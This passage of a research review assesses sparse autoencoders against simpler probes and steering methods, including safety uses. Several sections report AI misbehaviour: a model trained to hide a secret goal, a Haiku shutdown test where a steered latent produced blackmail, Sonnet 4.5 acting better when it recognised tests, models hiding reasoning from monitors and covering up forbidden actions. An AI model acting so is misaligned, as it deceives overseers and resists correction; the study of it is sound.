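A much cruder method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, later did well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still believes that interpretability could solve this kind of problem where almost nothing else can. Someone asked him whether such problems would come up in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Marks advises developers to try to get better data first, since that is often simpler.

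He also argues that the tests SAEs lost are weak evidence about SAEs in particular, because even a perfect SAE might not help a probe cope with unfamiliar data. When a method that uses no interpretability wins, he usually concludes that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought, which is a strange way to defend SAEs because it lowers the value of the whole field.

Nanda wasn't persuaded, replying that people care about detecting harmful intent and that he could have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than probes on it. The gap was large, which suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Another reader wondered whether the SAE had found the concept the model uses, which might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels, and suggested testing how well latents predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request.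 This seems a fairer test of whether an SAE describes the model, though a company that needs to detect harmful requests would still choose the probe.

Marks supports the newcomers but holds them to a demanding standard. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he asks researchers to back up their insights by solving a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve. Improving an SAE's reconstruction score doesn't meet that standard.

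### Whether the retreat went too far

agarriga, whose full name is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, thinks researchers gave up on SAEs too early. He calls them "humanity's best attempt to date" at finding the concepts a language model uses, and sees no other route to a full understanding of how such models think. He has no stake in past SAE work, since he studied small recurrent networks and SAEs never helped him.

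He concedes that SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations. But researchers can keep track of the rest by writing each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, x = x̂ + e, and treating e as one more component when they trace how the model reaches an answer. If e hardly affects the answer, the latents explain most of how the model reached it. If e has a large effect, researchers at least know that the SAE has missed something.

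He is also unconvinced by a finding that the usual way of training an SAE and automatically labelling its latents seemed to work equally well on a model with random weights. He suspects the automatic labelling is at fault, and expects it to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. He suggests improving SAEs by letting the choice of latents depend on earlier tokens, or by choosing latents with reinforcement learning. Researchers might also need to drop the assumption that each concept is a direction. These are reasonable ideas to try, but he doesn't report results for them.

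In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the larger goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares pursuing it to using a proper debugger on a program instead of adding print statements and guessing. He expects future AI systems to look very different from today's, so he wants to know why a safety method works and when it will stop working.

Gao sees progress since 2022, when researchers explained how a small model handles sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their explanation involved over two dozen attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does this by training new models that are easier to understand. Gao only guesses that the method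 will extend to existing models.

One can share Gao's ambition and still abandon SAEs, so this is not really a defence of them. His favoured approaches include training models with few connections and splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. He also describes an incentive that worked against good newcomer projects. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. Someone who adopts a slightly stricter test may do better work but produce a paper that looks no more impressive than the last one.

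One commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Even approximate explanations are difficult, because networks often compensate when researchers disable one part. The commenter liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue, but without full understanding as its goal.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts offers an academic defence of interpretability that doesn't depend on safety. He thinks AI urgently needs scientific theories and that interpretability is opening up new research in linguistics and cognitive science. He is also reluctant to dismiss any area because he has seen several supposed dead ends, including neural networks, become central to AI.

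In August 2025, Potts still had no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts would have been convinced that interpretability could serve safety if it had played a real part in the diagnosis or the fix. He advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety" and to win more converts by improving models, which is what plex worries about.

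His argument is a good one for a doctoral student who wants to know how language models work, but it is harder to apply to a MATS fellow, who was funded to reduce risks from AI.

### A model with a hidden goal

The best-known trial of SAEs on a safety problem is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave a language model a secret about reward models, the separate networks that companies often use in place of human judges to score a chatbot's answers during training. The team made up a set of biases that reward models supposedly have, meaning things they score highly although users don't want them. They then trained the language model to believe in these biases, act on them, and never admit knowing about them.

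The auditors saw only the model's strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and naming variables in Python code in a style that Python programmers avoid. These habits could have been unrelated, and the auditors had to discover what connected them.

Looking inside the model helped by showing that it represented the idea of reward model biases while it added the chocolate, and that this representation affected what it wrote. Marks sees this as early evidence that interpretability could distinguish a safe model from one that only behaves safely, because the answer was in the model's reasons for its behavior rather than in any one habit.

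SAEs helped in this game, but auditors could also succeed without them. Some techniques that used only the model's behaviour worked well, and so did semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. Marks took the success of semantic search as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized.

The result might be different in other settings. An outside auditor may have a model's weights but no training data to search. Marks also thinks that more capable models may become better at keeping secrets from people who only ask clever questions. Both points favour tools that look inside the model, but those tools need not be SAEs. And since the team planted the secret, the game can't measure how often real models have secrets like it.

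### Other uses in safety work

OpenAI has used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts behaving badly in general. Its researchers first compared a model before and after such training, picked the latents whose activity had changed most, and steered the model with each one to see which affected its behaviour. A latent's activity can change a lot without affecting behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for a better way to choose latents.

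They estimated how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. If a is the model's activation, ā its average activation, d the latent's direction and g the gradient, which gives the rate at which the answer becomes less likely as the activation changes, the estimate is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

A latent scores highly only if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. If g · d is −0.3 and the activity is 2 above average, the score is 0.6. A latent whose activity is 4 above average but has no effect on the answer scores 0, although the older method might have picked it. The estimate matters because OpenAI typically uses an SAE with 2 million latents, far too many to switch off one at a time.

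The team applied this to a model trained to give inaccurate health information. It collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and looked for latents that contributed more to the bad ones. It then did the same with a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first both times. It is associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

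This is a real discovery of the kind Peng and colleagues describe, because nobody had suggested in advance that provocative language connected the two problems. The SAE clearly helped, but it is unknown whether it was necessary, because the team compared its chosen latents only with SAE latents selected in other ways, including at random. A steering vector computed from the same pairs of answers would have been an obvious baseline.

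Anthropic still uses dictionaries of latents to audit its models, though these often come from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but use activations at one layer to reconstruct the outputs of later layers. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku generally recognizes the test and refuses to take part. The team had found several similar-looking latents related to desperation. Turning up one made Haiku resort to blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect.

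The latent that mattered was connected to later latents about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to latents about discussing it. To test whether such connections help in general, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which one in each group would change a model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each latent, and 0.355 when it also saw the connections and other information.

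The usual way of labelling a latent, by looking at the texts that activate it, was barely better than chance at identifying the one that affected the answer. The sample is small and the team deliberately chose difficult groups, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about case studies that rely on such labels. The dictionary helped the auditors by giving them candidates to test, but it probably wasn't essential, since the team expects the same analysis to work for directions found in other ways, including probes.

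An SAE also helped Anthropic investigate Claude Mythos, again without a comparison with simpler tools. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering worked better than more complex methods in a different study, of whether a Claude Sonnet model knew it was being tested.

At least one commercial product uses SAEs. In October 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire announced that it had worked with the Japanese firm Rakuten to deploy probes, trained on SAE latents, that detect personal information. Personal information is a known concept, and SAEs usually do worse than simpler methods at detecting known concepts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can sometimes compete on such tasks, especially when cost matters, and cite what appears to be this project. The detector includes an SAE, but an ordinary probe could in principle do the same job. Protecting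 personal data is also fairly different from addressing the dangers that MATS fellows wrote about in their research plans.

Newcomers contributed to these uses mostly through their earliest papers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing credit Cunningham's 2023 paper as one of their three sources for SAEs, but they don't cite BatchTopK or Switch SAEs, two of the designs that fellows produced during the boom. Later newcomers did more to show where SAEs fail. The position paper draws on the fellows' attempt to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model, and on Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with probes. These negative results helped show what SAEs are good for.

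### Anthropic's new priorities

The company that did most to popularize SAEs has since changed its approach. Its interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to split a network into understandable components and describe how they interact to produce behaviour, but a complete account of a model's workings has proved difficult to reach. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

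Lindsey thinks interpretability has become more urgent. Developers now catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but this is getting less reliable because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten thinking than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

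This supports people who bet on looking inside models, and Marks in particular, since behaviour alone may soon reveal less, but it gives less support to people who bet on SAEs. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on its products, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. One such tool, which Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder, gives researchers a passage of text to read instead of the list of active latents an SAE produces.

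Newcomers are already working on these tools. Another of the team's methods, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version from the Anthropic Fellows Program that discards sources of noise and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Anyone can try it on Neuronpedia, the website newcomers used during the boom to look up SAE latents.

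## Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods

Critics and defenders of the boom disagree first about whether SAEs do anything useful that a simpler method wouldn't do as well. Very few researchers checked during the boom. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and could name only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a downstream task and two in which they had failed.

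Most of the newer tests involve detecting a property or steering a model. For detection, researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful user requests. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and 4,046 training prompts that mixed harmful requests with harmless instructions. They combined some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play a character who answers anything. They also placed harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe that relied only on alarming words would make mistakes.

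The harder test used a separate set of 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that were not in the probes' training data. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes limited to one SAE latent failed to fit even the training prompts. With about 20 latents, they did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, but training them further on chats closed only about half the gap.

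The team had expected SAE probes to do better than linear probes on the unfamiliar set. A probe can learn coincidences in the particular training examples, cues that hold throughout the original data but nowhere else, or the property itself. With enough data, a probe stops learning the coincidences, but it can still learn the misleading cues. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can pick up many small cues of this kind. A probe limited to a few latents has less room for them, so if harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, the probe should rely on the latents for those concepts.

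Marks points out that this argument assumes a classifier copes better with new data when it relies on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He finds the case for that assumption somewhat weak. An invented example shows how a flawless dictionary could still lose. The dictionary has one latent for danger and one for commands, each latent responds perfectly to its concept, and half the prompts are harmful.

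| Latent | Active on harmful prompts in training | Active on harmless prompts in training | Correct in training | Correct if all new prompts are commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | 100% | 10% | 95% | 50% |
| Danger | 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

A probe limited to one latent picks "command" and then does no better than guessing on the new prompts. The dictionary isn't flawed, because being a command is also a real concept and a complete dictionary contains both the misleading cue and the right one.

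The DeepMind data originally had a similar flaw. The harmful examples were all instructions, so every question was in the harmless set. The team noticed this when one of its best latents turned out to respond to question marks, and it cleaned up the data before the final comparison. An SAE may therefore have contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, though they think they could have found the problem another way with more time.

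They also came to share some of Marks's doubts. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few concepts, or the SAE may represent the right concepts badly, miss some of them, or represent misleading cues as clearly as real ones. They guess that several of these are true at once, and they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have won. They also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which linear probes beat SAE probes on a different task, detecting deceptive behaviour.

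### A comparison across 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks in a MATS project with Nanda as senior author. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether the second half of a passage follows logically from the first. They used Gemma 2 9B again and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the original activations, the most important being logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe.

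With so many methods and datasets, some SAE probes will win by luck. To guard against this, the team imagined two practitioners who each pick the method that does best on validation data and only then see its test result. Only the first can choose SAE probes. When data was plentiful and balanced, the first practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the second.

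The team had expected SAEs to lose under easy conditions, so the real test was what happened when it made the tasks harder.

| Condition | What the team changed | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
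| Shifted data | Test examples altered on 8 tasks, for instance by translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

The validation data is misleading in the last two conditions, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On average across the datasets, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in all four conditions.

One of the shifted tasks, detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room", shows how an SAE probe can fail. A single latent scored 0.99 on English text, and its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", looked right. When the team translated the test examples into French, the score fell to 0.64. The latent is most active on the English phrase and doesn't respond to the French one. It was closer to a detector for the English phrase than for the concept of a living room, which the label and the English examples alone would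 not have shown.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe how their early results misled them. SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only because the pair had taken each method's best test score. When they chose between methods using validation data instead, they couldn't reliably tell which one would win, so the wins were probably due to chance.

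Kantamneni and Engels's main experiments used only the last token of each text, but SAE probes showed a bigger apparent advantage when they used every token. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and Engels tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. They then built a baseline that learns which tokens to pay attention to, and the share fell to 8.7%. Apparent SAE advantages shrank against stronger baselines often enough that they call it a clear pattern, which they found discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win".

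The most substantial objection came from a commenter who argued that even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent, could lose this contest for two reasons. First, the team used the same layer for every task, chosen because the baselines did best there. If the model doesn't represent a concept directly at that layer, an SAE can't supply a latent for it, but a linear probe can still combine many weakly related directions to get an answer. Second, some tasks may depend on hundreds of basic concepts, and a probe limited to 16 or 128 latents can't use them all. Someone agreed in reply that trying several layers would be fairer, but doubted that it would make a big difference.

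The commenter's ideal SAE would be extremely valuable for tracing how a model works, even if simpler methods beat it at probing. Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point, and probing performance is itself a proxy for usefulness. They also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the fellows' BatchTopK. Newer designs did slightly better at probing in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant.

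### Steering a model towards a concept

Probes only read a model's activations. People had also hoped to use SAEs to change a model's behaviour precisely, as the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration suggested they could. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers.

They used two Gemma 2 models and two layers in each. For every layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of SAE latents on Neuronpedia. Another language model wrote 144 labelled examples per concept, for methods that need them. A judge model then gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is

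score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, so is the overall score, so a model that just repeats "bridge bridge bridge" gets no credit. The team also tested how well most of the methods detect the same concepts.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
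| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means, the simple steering vector described earlier, beat SAEs at both tasks, but SAEs steered better than linear probes did. The direction a probe learns may separate two classes well but have little influence on what the model writes.

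Prompting is an awkward opponent on models trained to follow instructions, but it is still the method that a developer would try first.

The main objection to the test is that it chose latents by their labels. Many of those labels must have been inaccurate, because detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when the team used labelled examples to choose the latents instead. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor results are partly due to faulty automatic labelling. Even with latents chosen this way, though, SAEs were only about as good at detection as a classifier that counts words, and steering didn't improve.

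Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some latents mostly respond to the model's input, others mostly affect its output, and few do both. One latent was active on the word "primary". When they turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model repeated "school" over and over, as though continuing from "primary". Turning up another latent, which promotes the word "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

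People usually choose latents by looking at the texts that activate them, which finds the first kind. To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues ran the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with each latent turned up in turn, and checked whether the words that latent should promote became more likely. They then repeated part of AxBench on the larger Gemma model, using only the latents that passed.

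| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With filtering, SAE steering scored about three times as high as in AxBench, but about half as high as prompting. At layer 31, however, about three quarters of the gain appeared when Arad and colleagues reran the test without filtering. They suggest that the rerun may have drawn different instructions or that the judge model is unstable. Either could also have raised the other methods' scores in a rerun, but those scores come from the original test.

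The filter also means that the SAE score measures only how well an SAE steers when it has a suitable latent, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover every concept on the list. In another of their experiments, a much looser filter already removed about 60% of latents. A developer who needs to control one particular behaviour can't switch to another just because it has a good latent.

In a second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a latent that is active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each of 11 sites, chose a steering strength for each latent, and scored the results with AxBench's judging method. On several sites, SAE steering did about as well as LoRA had in the original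 test.

This comparison is also uneven. Tags like "baseball" are simpler than many of the Neuronpedia labels, and prompting also scored higher on them, while LoRA's score comes from the harder list. Jørgensen and Hansen do have one reason to think that the SAEs really improved. On the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed, whereas it had stayed wide with Neuronpedia labels. However, their method needs labelled data, and much of the appeal of SAEs in 2023 was that they didn't need any. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products, since they regard it as a form of "controlled damage" to the model. They value it mainly as a way to check that a latent matches its label.

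Researchers are still working on how to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking only the latents with the highest statistical scores gives worse steering than necessary. It suggests adding related latents whose directions resemble that of a probe, so the simpler method helps select latents for the SAE-based one.

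SAEs also did badly in a test of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the original activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. They warn that the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

One test, which used biographies of professors and nurses, was meant to suit SAEs. SHIFT stopped the classifier from relying on gender by switching off SAE latents, but a later test showed that deleting gendered words also worked well.

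Marks was impressed that, once someone knows about the misleading cue, the method can remove it without any labelled data that separates gender from profession. The only other technique he knew of that could work under those conditions was the concept bottleneck network, a model built so that its decisions pass through a set of named concepts. He doesn't claim that an SAE was needed to notice the problem.

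Deleting words works under those conditions too, at least in this case, because biographies show gender largely through words such as "she" and "his". The post that reported the result argues that SHIFT relied on latents for individual tokens. If so, removing those latents was an indirect way to delete the same words. The result is little evidence about cues that don't correspond to a list of words, such as a confident tone. Those cues would make a better test because deleting words couldn't remove them.

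Marks considers it a fair test of interpretability when people use their understanding of latents to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three of their shifted tasks, but with language models making the decisions. One model described the eight most relevant latents for each task, and another ranked them, ranking lower any that seemed misleading. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the score on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. The third task seemed to need all eight latents. In the "living room" task, the top-ranked latent was relevant, but it was the one that didn't work in French, so the probe still failed.

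### Stopping a model from noticing tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved especially well in them. When Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this awareness by steering, the rate rose to roughly 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late that year.

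The safety researcher Tim Hua explains that Anthropic steered a model with SAE latents and with pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario real and one that calls it fiction. Both methods made the model mention less often that it was being tested. DeepMind's researchers report that no method, including SAEs, beat a steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts. A year earlier, they would have predicted that SAEs would win, because they had hoped SAEs would isolate abstract concepts such as being in a test.

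This is the comparison most relevant to safety, since it concerned a leading model shortly before its release, and a failure to steer would have left Anthropic with a test it couldn't trust. It is also a single case, and it is hard to define which steering vector is "best". The vector that produces the most bad behaviour isn't necessarily the best, because it might contain something that itself makes the model behave badly. Google DeepMind considers that unlikely in this case but says researchers should check for it. Stopping the model from talking about tests isn't enough either, since several of Anthropic's vectors did that completely without making the model any more willing to commit blackmail in a staged scenario.

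SAEs did help earlier in the investigation. Hua notes that latents related to evaluations had become more active during training, which suggested that the model was increasingly representing its situation as a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, such features responded to the emails in the blackmail scenario. So SAEs gave researchers evidence about what had changed in the model, and two prompts were enough to act on that change.

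### Where sparse autoencoders won

SAEs most clearly beat simpler methods at finding things that nobody had specified. The best-measured example is the headline study described earlier, in which SAEs beat the alternatives at generating hypotheses. DeepMind's researchers also credit SAEs and their close relatives with revealing that models represent whether they recognize a person and that Claude plans its rhymes. They credit them, too, with finding the hidden goal in Anthropic's auditing game, though other methods worked as well in that case.

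Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods are more closely matched at finding flaws in data. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a standard collection of sentences that linguists use to test judgements of grammar. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

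The team could also find the mislabelled sentences by checking where logistic regression's predictions differed from the labels. In another dataset, the team used latents to discover that AI-written text tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space. They could detect the same problem by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it was most active on punctuation.

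Even so, Kantamneni and Engels found the work much easier with SAEs, because Neuronpedia already had labels and examples for each latent. They also suspect that their probe trick would miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important, since a probe has just one direction while an SAE gives a list of latents. They propose a benchmark in which people investigate many such problems in a short time, and think SAEs might do best on it. That seems a fair way to measure what SAEs are good at, though the comparison would have to include the time spent training the SAE.

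SAEs have also done better than simpler methods on a few tasks where the target was known in advance. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text, and beat the baselines when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues consider this task rather contrived, because regular expressions look so distinctive that an SAE can easily learn a latent for them. DeepMind's researchers also mention a classifier for personal information that works better with SAEs, though the advantage disappears when all the data is in English.

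Smith and colleagues take the shortage of such examples as evidence in itself. Many capable people had spent a year or more looking for uses, and a large advance should have been easier to demonstrate, even if any single failure might be due to a badly chosen task.

### Sparse autoencoders or interpretability in general

When a simpler method beats an SAE, the result may count against SAEs in particular or against studying a model's internals in general. Marks thinks less of the whole field when the winning method uses no interpretability. If the winning method also helps people understand the model, he thinks less only of SAEs and more of the interpretability method that beat them. He doesn't count linear probes as interpretability when people use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction the probes learned.

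DeepMind's researchers care more about whether a method uses the model's internals at all. They accept that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't strictly interpretability, because it required little understanding of the model. But it did require skills that interpretability researchers have and most others don't.

| Task | Simpler method that won or tied | Uses the model's internals | Helps people understand the model |
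| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests and the 113 datasets | Linear probe | Yes | No |
| Finding flaws in data | Linear probe, examined on other text | Yes | Partly |
| Steering towards a concept | Prompting | No | No |
| Removing gender | Deleting words | No | No |
| Suppressing test awareness | Steering vector | Yes | No |

Marks would judge by the last column, where interpretability does badly nearly everywhere. DeepMind's researchers would judge by the column before it, where the results look much better and support moving people from SAEs to probes and steering vectors. By either column, using a model's internals is a poor way to steer it towards an ordinary concept, because prompting beat every method in AxBench that edits activations.

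Marks agrees that the many people who saw SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents should now think much less of the method. He never expected such a list himself, and had treated SAEs as a fancy way of grouping activations, loosely tied to what the model computes. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

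One result from the harmful-request test shows a failing of the SAEs themselves. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. This probe could use all the latents at once, so Marks's doubts about relying on a few concepts don't apply to it. Its score was only about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chats. Its score of about 0.95 on the unfamiliar prompts means it ranked one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. A perfect SAE would reconstruct every activation exactly, but these had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for new jailbreaks.

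## Whether the many papers added up to progress

Many papers from the boom reported that SAEs were getting better, which is possible even for a method that still loses to linear probes. If those gains were real and built on one another, the newcomers who produced them were making progress even before anyone had a use for the result.

### How a new design became a paper

Most work on improving SAEs, according to Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, mainly checked whether a new design reconstructed activations better at a given level of sparsity. Researchers train the old and new designs with various numbers of active latents and plot the reconstruction error of each. If the new curve is lower, they have a result. These are the designs that other papers compare most often:

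| Design | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU (2023) | The original design, which penalizes the total activity of the latents |
| Gated (2024) | Decides which latents are active separately from how strong they are, because the penalty also weakens the latents it keeps |
| TopK (2024) | Drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of latents per token |
| JumpReLU (2024) | Learns a threshold for each latent and switches the latent off below it |
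| BatchTopK (2024) | Applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of tokens |
| Matryoshka (2024) | Also trains the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation without the rest |

Matryoshka SAEs are the exception in this list, because they usually reconstruct activations slightly worse than TopK or BatchTopK. Bussmann and Leask, the fellows who developed BatchTopK, described them with Nanda in December 2024. Matryoshka SAEs help with feature absorption, a flaw that Chanin, Bloom and others had reported that September in the paper Bloom supervised at LASR.

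Absorption happens when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose a model represents "mammal" as the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for pigs, so its activation on text about pigs is (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild this activation perfectly.

| Dictionary | Active latents on a text about pigs | Sparsity penalty (λ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate concepts | "mammal" at 1, "pig" at 1 | 2 |
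| Absorbed | "pig", with direction (0.71, 0.71), at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favors the absorbed version because its loss is lower. But its "mammal" latent now means "mammal, except pigs", and someone reading the texts that activate it most would probably miss the exception. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might work on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, which would be a serious problem for anyone using it as an alarm.

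A Matryoshka SAE is trained to minimize the sum of the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, each consisting of the first m latents for a different m. If the smallest dictionary contains "mammal" but not "pig", its squared error on the pig text is 2 with "mammal" off and 1 with it on. The lower error pushes training toward keeping "mammal" on for pigs.

### What SAEBench found

SAEBench began as a MATS project. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, including the six above, and scored them on eight metrics.

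| Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a latent misses its own concept because other latents have taken over |
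| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact and leave related facts alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class |

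Sparse autoencoders that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better on other metrics. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka was third from last. Yet Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics, namely absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, but they worsened absorption and SCR for most designs. A researcher who chose by reconstruction, as was usual, would therefore have picked a worse design for these purposes and probably too large a dictionary.

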